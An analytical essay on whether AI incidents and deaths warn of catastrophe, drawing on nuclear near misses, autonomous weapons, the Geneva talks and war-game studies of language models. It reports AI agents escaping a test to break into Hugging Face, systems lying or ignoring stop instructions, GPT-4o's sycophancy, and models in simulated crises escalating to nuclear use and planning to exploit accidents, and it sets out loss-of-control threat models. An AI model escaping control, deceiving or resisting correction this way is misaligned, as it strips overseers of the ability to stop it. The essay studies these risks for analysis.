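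Measuring whether a technology is becoming safer requires data on how much it is used. Aviation has this data, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Among AI systems, self-driving cars come closest to having it, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and publishes the miles they drive. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, concludes that these cars are becoming more common and safer per mile. The federal crash reports lack matching mileage for most companies. Abraham and colleagues found that statistical models of incidents reported in the press could not determine the risk without expert judgement, even with California's data to check against.

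The registers cannot show whether AI as a whole is becoming deadlier, or whether chatbots kill more people than autonomous weapons. Nobody publishes how many drones armies launch in self-targeting mode, or how many strikes use targeting software. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because a death in rural Somalia is much less likely to be recorded than one in San Francisco.

New laws will help regulators more than the public. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to authorities but does not require those authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 does not require public disclosure either, and neither does a similar New York law that takes effect in 2027.

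## When an accident is evidence of a coming disaster

Most fatal accidents would happen whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so even a complete register of deaths could not show whether one is. A single event can be more informative than a long list if events of that kind seldom happen unless something worse is coming.

### How far one event should move an estimate

An event is evidence of a coming catastrophe to the degree that it is likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns this into a calculation. If C stands for "a catastrophe is coming" and E for the event, then:

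P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the estimated chance of a catastrophe before the event, and P(C | E) is the estimate after it. P(E | C) is the chance of the event if a catastrophe is coming, and P(E | not C) is its chance otherwise. The new estimate is the chance of both the event and a catastrophe, divided by the overall chance of the event.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and then a factory robot crushes a technician. With so many robots at work, a death like this is nearly certain within a few years either way. If its chance is 99% with a catastrophe coming and 95% without, the estimate barely moves:

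0.99 × 0.10 / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 10.4%

Now take an event with a 30% chance on the path to catastrophe and a 3% chance otherwise:

0.30 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90) ≈ 53%

The formula does not include the number of deaths, so the second event could be evidence even if it hurt nobody. A strike that kills 150 people is weak evidence if armies with outdated files would bomb the wrong building anyway. Quiet years also change the estimate, which falls from 10% to about 7% if the second event could have happened but did not.

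More deaths of the first kind add little evidence. Twenty of them would raise the estimate to about 20% if each were independent evidence, but they are not, because whatever made the first one likely also makes the rest likely. The press also picks out the strangest cases, so anyone using the formula should consider how likely the event was to be reported as well as how likely it was to happen.

It is hard to estimate how likely an accident would be if the worst outcome were coming, and how likely it would be otherwise. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which sceptics said that AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the danger only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This implies that they think such disasters are about 2.5 times as likely if the worst outcome is coming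 as if it is not. Someone who started at 10% and used the same ratio would end up at 22%. The sceptics' small increase is therefore consistent with their low starting estimate, though they may be wrong about the ratio.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A precursor is a lesser event that shares part of the causal chain of a possible disaster. The nuclear industry has one of the clearest examples.

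On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio cut the water supply to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a data sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The valve's control circuit was missing a relay.

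Cooling water was now escaping, but the operators' main gauge showed a rising water level. It measured the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing that level up. The operators concluded there was too much water and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. Pressure fell by more than half in 21 minutes, according to NRC records. After 20 to 25 minutes, somebody realised the valve was open and shut a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and the event had no serious consequences.

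On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. They saw the pressurizer level rising and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This time the reactor had been close to full power and the leak lasted more than two hours. Much of the core was uncovered, and part of it melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that if the operators had left the emergency water alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

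After Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the same thing had happened at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". An NRC official and an engineer at another power company raised the same problem more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody passed any of these warnings on to the plants.

Davis-Besse was good evidence because it exposed a fault that other plants shared. Its shift supervisor, Derivan, emphasizes training in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. A careless crew would have been a local problem, but if competent operators made the wrong move because of their training, operators at other plants were likely to make it too.

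### How the regulator scores a near miss

In the summer of 1979, the NRC set up a programme to find precursors, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts use a mathematical model of the plant that gives the probability that each pump, valve or operator will fail. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed, then calculate the probability that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the core to be damaged. If equipment was out of order but nothing set off an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

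A result of at least one in a million generally makes the event a precursor, and one in a thousand makes it a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress. The scores vary enormously:

| Event | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled safety systems | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: faulty instruments hid a loss of cooling water to the steam generators | 30% |
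| Davis-Besse, 1977: the stuck valve | 0.1% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: damage to the reactor vessel's lid, along with other faults | 0.6% |

At Browns Ferry, workers improvised repairs with spare parts that no one was required to stock, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. The score gives credit for safeguards that were likely to work and very little for luck.

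Three Mile Island is not on the list because its core was actually damaged. The NRC lists 28 significant precursors between June 1973 and that accident. Their scores add up to 0.91, so about one case of core damage was to be expected in those years, and there was one. The match is partly luck, the analysts scored the events afterwards, and Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for more than three quarters of the total. Still, the near misses gave about the right estimate for a período when there had been no actual disasters.

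The 1977 event's low score shows a limit of the method, which measures how close one plant came to disaster on one day but not how many other plants had the same weakness.

Nobody can produce such a score for an AI system, because no model lists the safeguards between a given incident and a catastrophe or gives their failure rates. We don't need a score to judge an accident in which a robot arm pins a technician, because it ends when the arm stops and no plausible series of further failures leads from there to a loss of control over AI. An AI agent's escape from a test environment is harder to judge. The agent has got past at least one safeguard that would also have to fail in a catastrophe, but nobody knows how many are left.

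Most policy definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require actual harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). This makes events that cause no harm easy to miss. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that the NRC's rules, by contrast, cover many events that came nowhere near causing harm. A register that required actual harm would have left out Davis-Besse.

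### Heinrich's ratio

Counting small accidents is easier than modelling, but shouldn't replace it. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers have drawn these ratios as a triangle ever since, and many concluded that cutting the small accidents at the bottom would prevent the serious ones at the top.

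Heinrich's ratio is hard to defend. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, safety engineer Fred Manuele noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why, and that Heinrich's original files no longer exist, so nobody can now check the work. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) treats the ratio as a myth that the profession should give up.

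A fixed ratio would be doubtful even with perfect records. Heinrich was writing about similar accidents, and the ratio makes some sense only if minor and fatal accidents have the same causes, as when the same kind of fall from a ladder bruises one worker and kills another. The managers of BP's Texas City refinery took comfort from a falling rate of personal injuries in the years before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005, but that rate did not measure the condition of the equipment that exploded.

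*AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) says that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions in July 2026, almost double June's figure. There is no reason to think that Heinrich's ratio of one major accident to 300 small incidents applies to these reports. An assistant that ignores an instruction to stop editing a file may have the same underlying fault as one that would resist a shutdown, or it may have lost track of a long conversation. Wider use may also explain part of the rise.

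### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident at Three Mile Island and came to a more pessimistic view than the engineers who wanted better valves and training. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will produce disasters however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot see what is happening. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

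Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that might be expected to have frequent disasters but rarely did. One example was American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, moving deck, often at night. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, had several people check the same thing, and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. These organisations also rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes.

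The dispute is still open. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons, which seemed highly reliable because none had gone off by accident. He found a long series of close calls, some caused by the safety measures themselves, and judged Perrow closer to the truth. Carrier crews also practised the same operation thousands of times with machines they understood, an advantage few organisations share.

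If Perrow is right, the structure of the system matters most, and a Patriot battery that gives its crew a few seconds to overrule a computer is worrying even in a year when it shoots down no friendly aircraft. If the Berkeley researchers are right, the best evidence is what an organisation does after a near miss. In that case, a worse accident is less likely at a factory that closes the gap in its fence after a death than at a military command that bypasses alerts about outdated intelligence.

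Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think AI companies can't learn in this way. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts these companies with NASA. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft could trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe. When a model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. The contrast is a bit too strong, since OpenAI did trace GPT-4o's flattery to a particular training signal, and Uber found the flaw that made its software discard its record of Elaine Herzberg's movements. But identifying the signal that made a model worse falls far short of understanding how the model works internally.

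### Will anyone recognise the alarm?

A warning shot is a harmful AI incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger and might prompt action. An event can do one without the other. A gruesome robot accident might cause an outcry even if it is almost no evidence of a larger danger, while a very informative near miss might get little attention.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, explained why people may not act on good evidence. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, because most alarms are false. But the bell lets everyone know that everyone else has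 heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argued that no clear alarm will ever warn people about advanced AI. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how soon it will arrive. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later. A milestone can also turn out to be easier than people had assumed. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, experts concluded that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky expected warning signs, but wrote that they are "always going to be arguable".

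He was writing about how to tell that human-level AI is near, not how to interpret a fatal accident. The essayist Gwern extended the point to accidents, writing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since people can disagree about whether the same event is a warning or a minor bug. For example, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* observes that some people take the Cold War's nuclear near misses as proof of danger, while others take them as proof that the system held.

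If Anyone Builds It adds that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will come from a weaker system. Companies could then say that the real problem was a terrorist, or that a smarter model would have refused to help. The page's other example is COVID-19. Experts still debate whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but that possibility did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses.

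Others expect a clear case to have more effect. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought that catching a model copying itself out of its developer's computers would be enough, if only an attempt to escape could explain what it did. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. This implies that he would support such action if the evidence came. AI executives are preparing for demands to regulate or even halt advanced AI after a major cyberattack, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*, which relays an Axios report of October 2026. Insiders thought such an attack could come within six to 12 months.

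A partial test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reactions were about as divided as Yudkowsky would have predicted. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted Soares calling the break-in a warning shot. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that the same abilities help defenders, and that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money. Others were unsurprised because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its own test.

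Governments and companies took some action anyway. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office opened an investigation and that six large companies signed a White House accord committing them to several layers of controls and audits. But no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such a breakout, and no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws that require reports.

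Yudkowsky therefore seems right that people will not agree on what an event means, but legislators seldom wait for everyone to agree. Whether they do anything useful probably depends on what they already believed. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a warning shot works only on people who already know what it would confirm. Davis-Besse fits this well, because the engineers who understood the fault saw the event as a warning, while the people who could have told other plants saw only that somebody had closed a valve in time.

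### Catastrophe by accumulation

The discussion so far has treated an ordinary death only as a possible sign of a separate, much larger event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the "decisive" picture, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. The paper also describes an "accumulative" picture, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

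Kasirzadeh illustrates the second picture with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers break into systems through household devices, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has removed close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, even though no single AI has seized control.

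On this view, a lesser harm can be part of the cause of a disaster. Bayes' rule then covers only part of the question, because a death that provides no new evidence may still do lasting damage. But most deaths do not leave society weaker, and the damage that builds up depends on repair as well as harm. Suppose AI does two units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and people repair a fifth of the total. The damage levels off at 2 / 0.2 = 10 units. If repair then falls to a tenth, the damage rises towards 20, and a country that would collapse at 15 gets there in about seven years, even though the yearly harm never increased.

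The units are imaginary, and nobody knows where the threshold is, a question Kasirzadeh leaves to others. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore hard to test, since almost any harm can be counted toward the threshold, and a world that avoids catastrophe would have plenty of the same harms. The hypothesis does suggest that deaths linked to a weaker ability to correct mistakes deserve attention. After the die-casting operator's death in 1984, his employer built a better fence, which left the plant safer than before. By contrast, the staff cuts at the Pentagon's civilian protection office reduced the military's ability to correct its mistakes, and would have done so even if no missile had hit the school in Minab.

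## Whether removing human approval in war leads to loss of control

An officer who has to approve each attack has a chance to catch a mistake before it kills someone. Nobody has that chance once a drone without a radio link has taken off. Armies that launch such drones give up some of their ability to correct errors, and some researchers think competition will push them to give up much more. Their argument is the strongest reason to treat the battlefield deaths as a warning, partly because it doesn't require AI to be malicious or even very clever.

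### The competitive-pressure argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Jamming and the speed of modern fighting make human approval costly.
2. An army that drops approval gains an advantage.
3. Its enemy does the same to avoid losing.
4. The two sides' machines then react to each other faster than people can step in, so a small mistake can grow into a war that nobody chose.
5. Armies and governments come to depend on the machines so much that they can't take the decisions back.

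Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, described the danger of accidental escalation in *Army of None* (2018). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes something close to the final step. The conclusion depends on all five steps happening. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the whole chain at about 17%, which is still high for a catastrophe.

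Some writers go from removing human approval to losing control without explaining the steps between them. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), Rebecca Gordon describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping an army's constraints, then says this is already happening in Ukraine. But the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had not escaped human control, since it flew where people had sent it.

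### What an army gains by dropping approval

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot hits a correct target on 70% of flights when the radio link holds, while self-targeting software does so on 35% of flights. If jamming breaks the link on more than half of flights, the pilot's overall success rate falls below 35%. The software then hits more correct targets, even though it is only half as good as a pilot with a working link. The pressure to remove human approval therefore depends on how bad the jamming is.

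The calculation leaves out strikes on the wrong target. An army that worries about hitting civilians or its own troops will wait for better software, so the less careful side is likely to remove human approval first.

The advantage has probably been small so far. The drone maker behind the Bakhmut test says his side never adopted the method widely. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists who want a ban say armies have used such drones only in select instances. But both Russia and Ukraine were testing them in 2026, which suggests both expect the advantage to grow.

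Speed is a weaker reason than jamming for dropping human approval of attacks on ground targets. The US military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Giving each decision ten minutes would take about 167 officers working at once, which a large army could supply. Speed matters much more in defence against incoming missiles, where a crew may have only seconds to respond.

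### Whether the enemy follows

It is hard to tell whether Russia and Ukraine are copying each other or responding separately to the same jamming. The history of other weapons gives some idea of how well countries stick to limits when a neighbour threatens them. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but Russia did not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began leaving it. This is very close to what we would expect if the argument were right.

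Restraint has lasted longer with lasers designed to blind people. Governments agreed to ban them in 1995, and no army is known to have used them on a large scale since. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. Where a fibre-optic cable can keep a drone's pilot in charge despite jamming, armies also give up fairly little by continuing to require human approval.

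Some militaries have policies that require human involvement, but they don't necessarily require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander may exercise before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that once a drone is jammed, only the choices people made before launch still affect what it does. In Zaporizhzhia, he writes, the operators chose "a target category, not a victim".

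Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack is stricter, but a government can rewrite a policy much faster than it can leave a treaty. Such policies are therefore a reason to expect a delay in removing human approval, but only weak evidence that the requirement will last through a long war.

### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre uses a stock market crash as a model for accidental escalation. On 6 May 2010 a large American investor started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of them and began trading them back and forth. US regulators later found that in one 14-second period these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. An exchange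 in Chicago then automatically paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered most of the loss.

The trading programs broadly worked as designed. Nobody had tested them together, because trading firms keep their methods secret. Armies are even more secretive. If two navies' robot boats patrolled the same strait, one boat's software might classify a sharp turn as an attack and fire. The other side's boats would fire back, as programmed, and coastal missile batteries could join in. Scharre calls this a "flash war" and notes that there is no referee to pause it.

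He also describes a case in which a person did pause, in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so, whereas a machine programmed to pass on every warning would have passed this one on.

The comparison with markets has a serious weakness because weapons are much slower than trades and most can be used only once. A program can buy and sell the same contract many times a second, while a drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover 10 km. Commanders might be unable to stop the drones already in the air, but they would have time to forbid the next launch. A clash between drone fleets would therefore probably end once the drones already launched were used up, unless machines also controlled the launches.

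But a few minutes could be enough to convince a government that a war had begun, and its leaders might then escalate. Cyberweapons fit Scharre's model better because they move as fast as trades and their users can copy them.

No publicly known clash between armies has escalated this way. Armies could make such escalation less likely by giving their weapons a time limit, a boundary they can't cross, or a rule against returning fire without permission. Requiring permission would bring back the delay that armies were trying to remove, so the same competitive pressure would discourage them from adopting that rule.

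### Batteries, mines and the power to stop

Drones also run out of power. A small quadcopter usually flies for well under an hour and carries at most a few kilograms of explosive. It can't build or launch its own replacement, so commanders can stop a campaign by not launching more drones. For that reason, no known use of drones comes close to a loss of control.

Defenders of the argument can reply that these limits apply to each drone and not to an army's dependence on drones. An army that had stopped training pilots might be able to switch off its self-targeting drones only by accepting defeat. That is a fair point, but the army would still have a choice, even if a terrible one. Nuclear powers have for decades kept weapons they were afraid to give up, and have still controlled whether to fire them.

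For more than a century, mines have killed people without a human approving each attack, and homing torpedoes have done so since the Second World War. A mine is even harder to call off than a drone, because it can remain deadly for decades after the war. Mines have killed huge numbers of civilians, but they have not led to a loss of control in the narrow sense.

The best reply is that mines don't move or react to the enemy's mines, so one explosion can't set off a chain of attacks and counterattacks. This reply probably succeeds, but it narrows the argument. The useful evidence would be cases of machines reacting to each other, and neither Zaporizhzhia nor Bakhmut involved that.

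In *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026), the cybersecurity strategist Matthew Rosenquist draws a different warning from the Zaporizhzhia deaths. He thinks autonomous weapons can be lawful and useful, and that the gravest danger is governments deliberately using them against civilians. A government that did this would be misusing weapons it fully controlled.

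### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control more slowly, without any AI seizing power. In their view, economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do those jobs more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, who then lose their influence over it.

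In war, the influence people could lose is the ability to refuse orders. A ruler who depends on soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to fight, and they may desert or decline to fire on a crowd. With enough autonomous weapons, the ruler would have less to fear from such refusals.

The war in Ukraine is far from a loss of human control. Both armies still need very large numbers of soldiers. Software that chooses a drone's target takes over one decision from one person, and people still build, program and launch the drone.

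The theory also doesn't depend on removing approval. Officers approved the strike on the school in Minab, though they had reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. An army could have people approve every attack while they understood less and less of what they were approving. Counting only the killings that nobody approved wouldn't show this decline in understanding. But the theory is as hard to test as Kasirzadeh's accumulative picture.

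### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also contribute to escalation by advising leaders. Researchers have tested this by letting language models play the leaders themselves.

In an early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight imaginary countries, all run by the same language model, interact for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all now long out of date, in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent.

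In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Pairs of models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose actions, which didn't have to match their announcements and took effect at the same time. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, with no numbers to rank them.

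| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be as mild as an alert, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

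The rule most relevant to Scharre's argument occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected model was told that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models planned to exploit the impression these accidents had made. Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to this rule, but his footnotes describe them as the model's choices. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately.

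The percentages rest on only 14 appearances per model, so even Claude's zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. Every player was a model, so the games can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. The prompts also cast the models as leaders of rival superpowers, one of them inclined to take risks, and no real lives were at stake. Payne's results are a good reason not to let a language model run a nuclear crisis, but they are much weaker evidence about a drone whose software recognises fuel tanks or an officer who uses a model to summarise reports.

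### The Geneva conference

Governments had a chance to start negotiating binding rules in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

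*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether it should be binding.

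The main positions were:

- **Russia** said existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It blocked the agenda on the first day and reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate".
- **The United States** preferred voluntary guidelines and proposed five more years of talks about them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Its position had hardened over the previous six months, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.
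- **China** expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian. This may commit it to little. In a 2022 paper, China described the weapons it considered unacceptable so narrowly that they had to be impossible to stop once started and able to evolve by learning on their own.
- **The International Committee of the Red Cross** wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and that restrict the rest. It regretted the result. Three days later its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control", in a speech published by the ICRC (2026).

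The result fits the competitive-pressure argument, since two of the countries with the most to gain from these weapons resisted limits on them. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier. States that want a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Compliance with any treaty would be hard to check, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into one that picks its own targets.

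### The understanding between Trump and Xi

In the same week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

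As Bessent described it, the understanding would not stop either army from using self-targeting drones, because a strike on one truck is not a major operation and the person who launches the drone is arguably "involved". The understanding could still help keep a local clash from becoming a large war, which is the most dangerous step in the argument. Xi and Joe Biden reached a similar understanding in 2024, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises cover decisions that leaders already have strong reasons to keep for themselves, which makes them easier to believe and less of a concession.

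### Signs that the later steps are happening

Several observations would make the argument much stronger:

- **An army drops its approval rule because of the enemy.** The clearest case would be Ukraine lifting its ban and giving Russian autonomous drones as the reason.
- **Machines escalate against each other.** Time-stamped records would have to show each side's weapons firing in response to the other's before any commander gave an order, in a clash that grew beyond what either side had authorised. Armies would probably have to fit recorders that survive the attack.
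- **A halt doesn't take effect.** Ceasefires are a natural test because both governments have ordered their forces to stop. Even a Harpy can stay up for only about nine hours, so if self-targeting strikes continued on the second day, somebody or something would still be launching them.
- **An army can't do without a weapon it knows is faulty.** South Africa took its Oerlikon guns out of service after the deaths at Lohatla. An army that kept using autonomous weapons after they had repeatedly killed its own soldiers, because it no longer had crews to replace them, would be showing the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

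There is no public evidence of the last three. The argument would be weaker if, for example, armies went back to piloted drones when jamming eased, or ceasefires took effect on time in wars where both sides had used self-targeting weapons heavily.

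## Whether any AI has killed against its operators' wishes

No AI system is publicly known to have caused a death because the death helped it achieve an aim, when its operators would have stopped it if they could. That is the kind of killing that people who fear a loss of control have in mind. Machines have often killed people against their operators' wishes in the broader sense that the operators did not want the deaths. For example, Uber did not want its test car to kill Elaine Herzberg, and the US Army did not want a Patriot battery to shoot down Nathan White.

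The best argument against reading the deaths as a warning starts from this absence. To cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, an AI system would need three properties:

- It pursues aims that its developers and operators did not want it to have.
- It resists correction, for example by preventing people from stopping, changing or replacing it.
- It can extend its reach to computers, money, weapons or people that nobody gave it access to.

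People can usually cope with any one of these alone. OpenAI could withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days because the model did nothing to prevent it. If a system resists being switched off but can't reach beyond one computer, somebody can stop it by cutting the power. Ordinary software spreads to billions of devices, but its makers can still update it.

### Testing six deaths for the three properties

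| Case | Did the system pursue an unwanted aim? | Did it resist correction? | Did it extend its reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die-casting robot, 1984 | No | No, it kept pressing because its program had not finished | No |
| Patriot battery and Nathan White, 2003 | No, it misclassified a plane | No, the crew could hold fire | No |
| Uber's test car, 2018 | No, it mispredicted where a pedestrian would go | No, Uber could change the software | No |
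| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Apparently not, but only the Ukrainian side has read the code | Untested, since nobody could contact it in flight | No |
| Maven and the school in Minab, 2026 | No sign of it, but the Pentagon has not published its review | No sign of it | No, though people have since given it more tasks |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine, 2025 | Uncertain | No sign of it | No sign of it |

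If the Ukrainian investigators are right, nobody could have recalled the Zaporizhzhia drone after launch, because its makers had left out the antenna. That is very different from a drone receiving an order to turn back and evading it.

ChatGPT is the hardest to classify. OpenAI did not want it to be sycophantic, but sycophancy hardly counts as an aim, because a flattering reply need not be a step towards anything else. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Nobody has shown that the model sought their help, but their protest shows that a popular AI system can be hard to withdraw even if it does nothing to protect itself.

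A death can be a warning without having all three properties. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was an informative precursor even though it damaged no fuel. One clear "yes" in the table would be enough to make a death worrying as a warning, but there isn't one, so these deaths should not be treated as early cases of AI escaping control. This doesn't show that AI systems that haven't killed anyone lack the three properties.

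### AI as a normal technology

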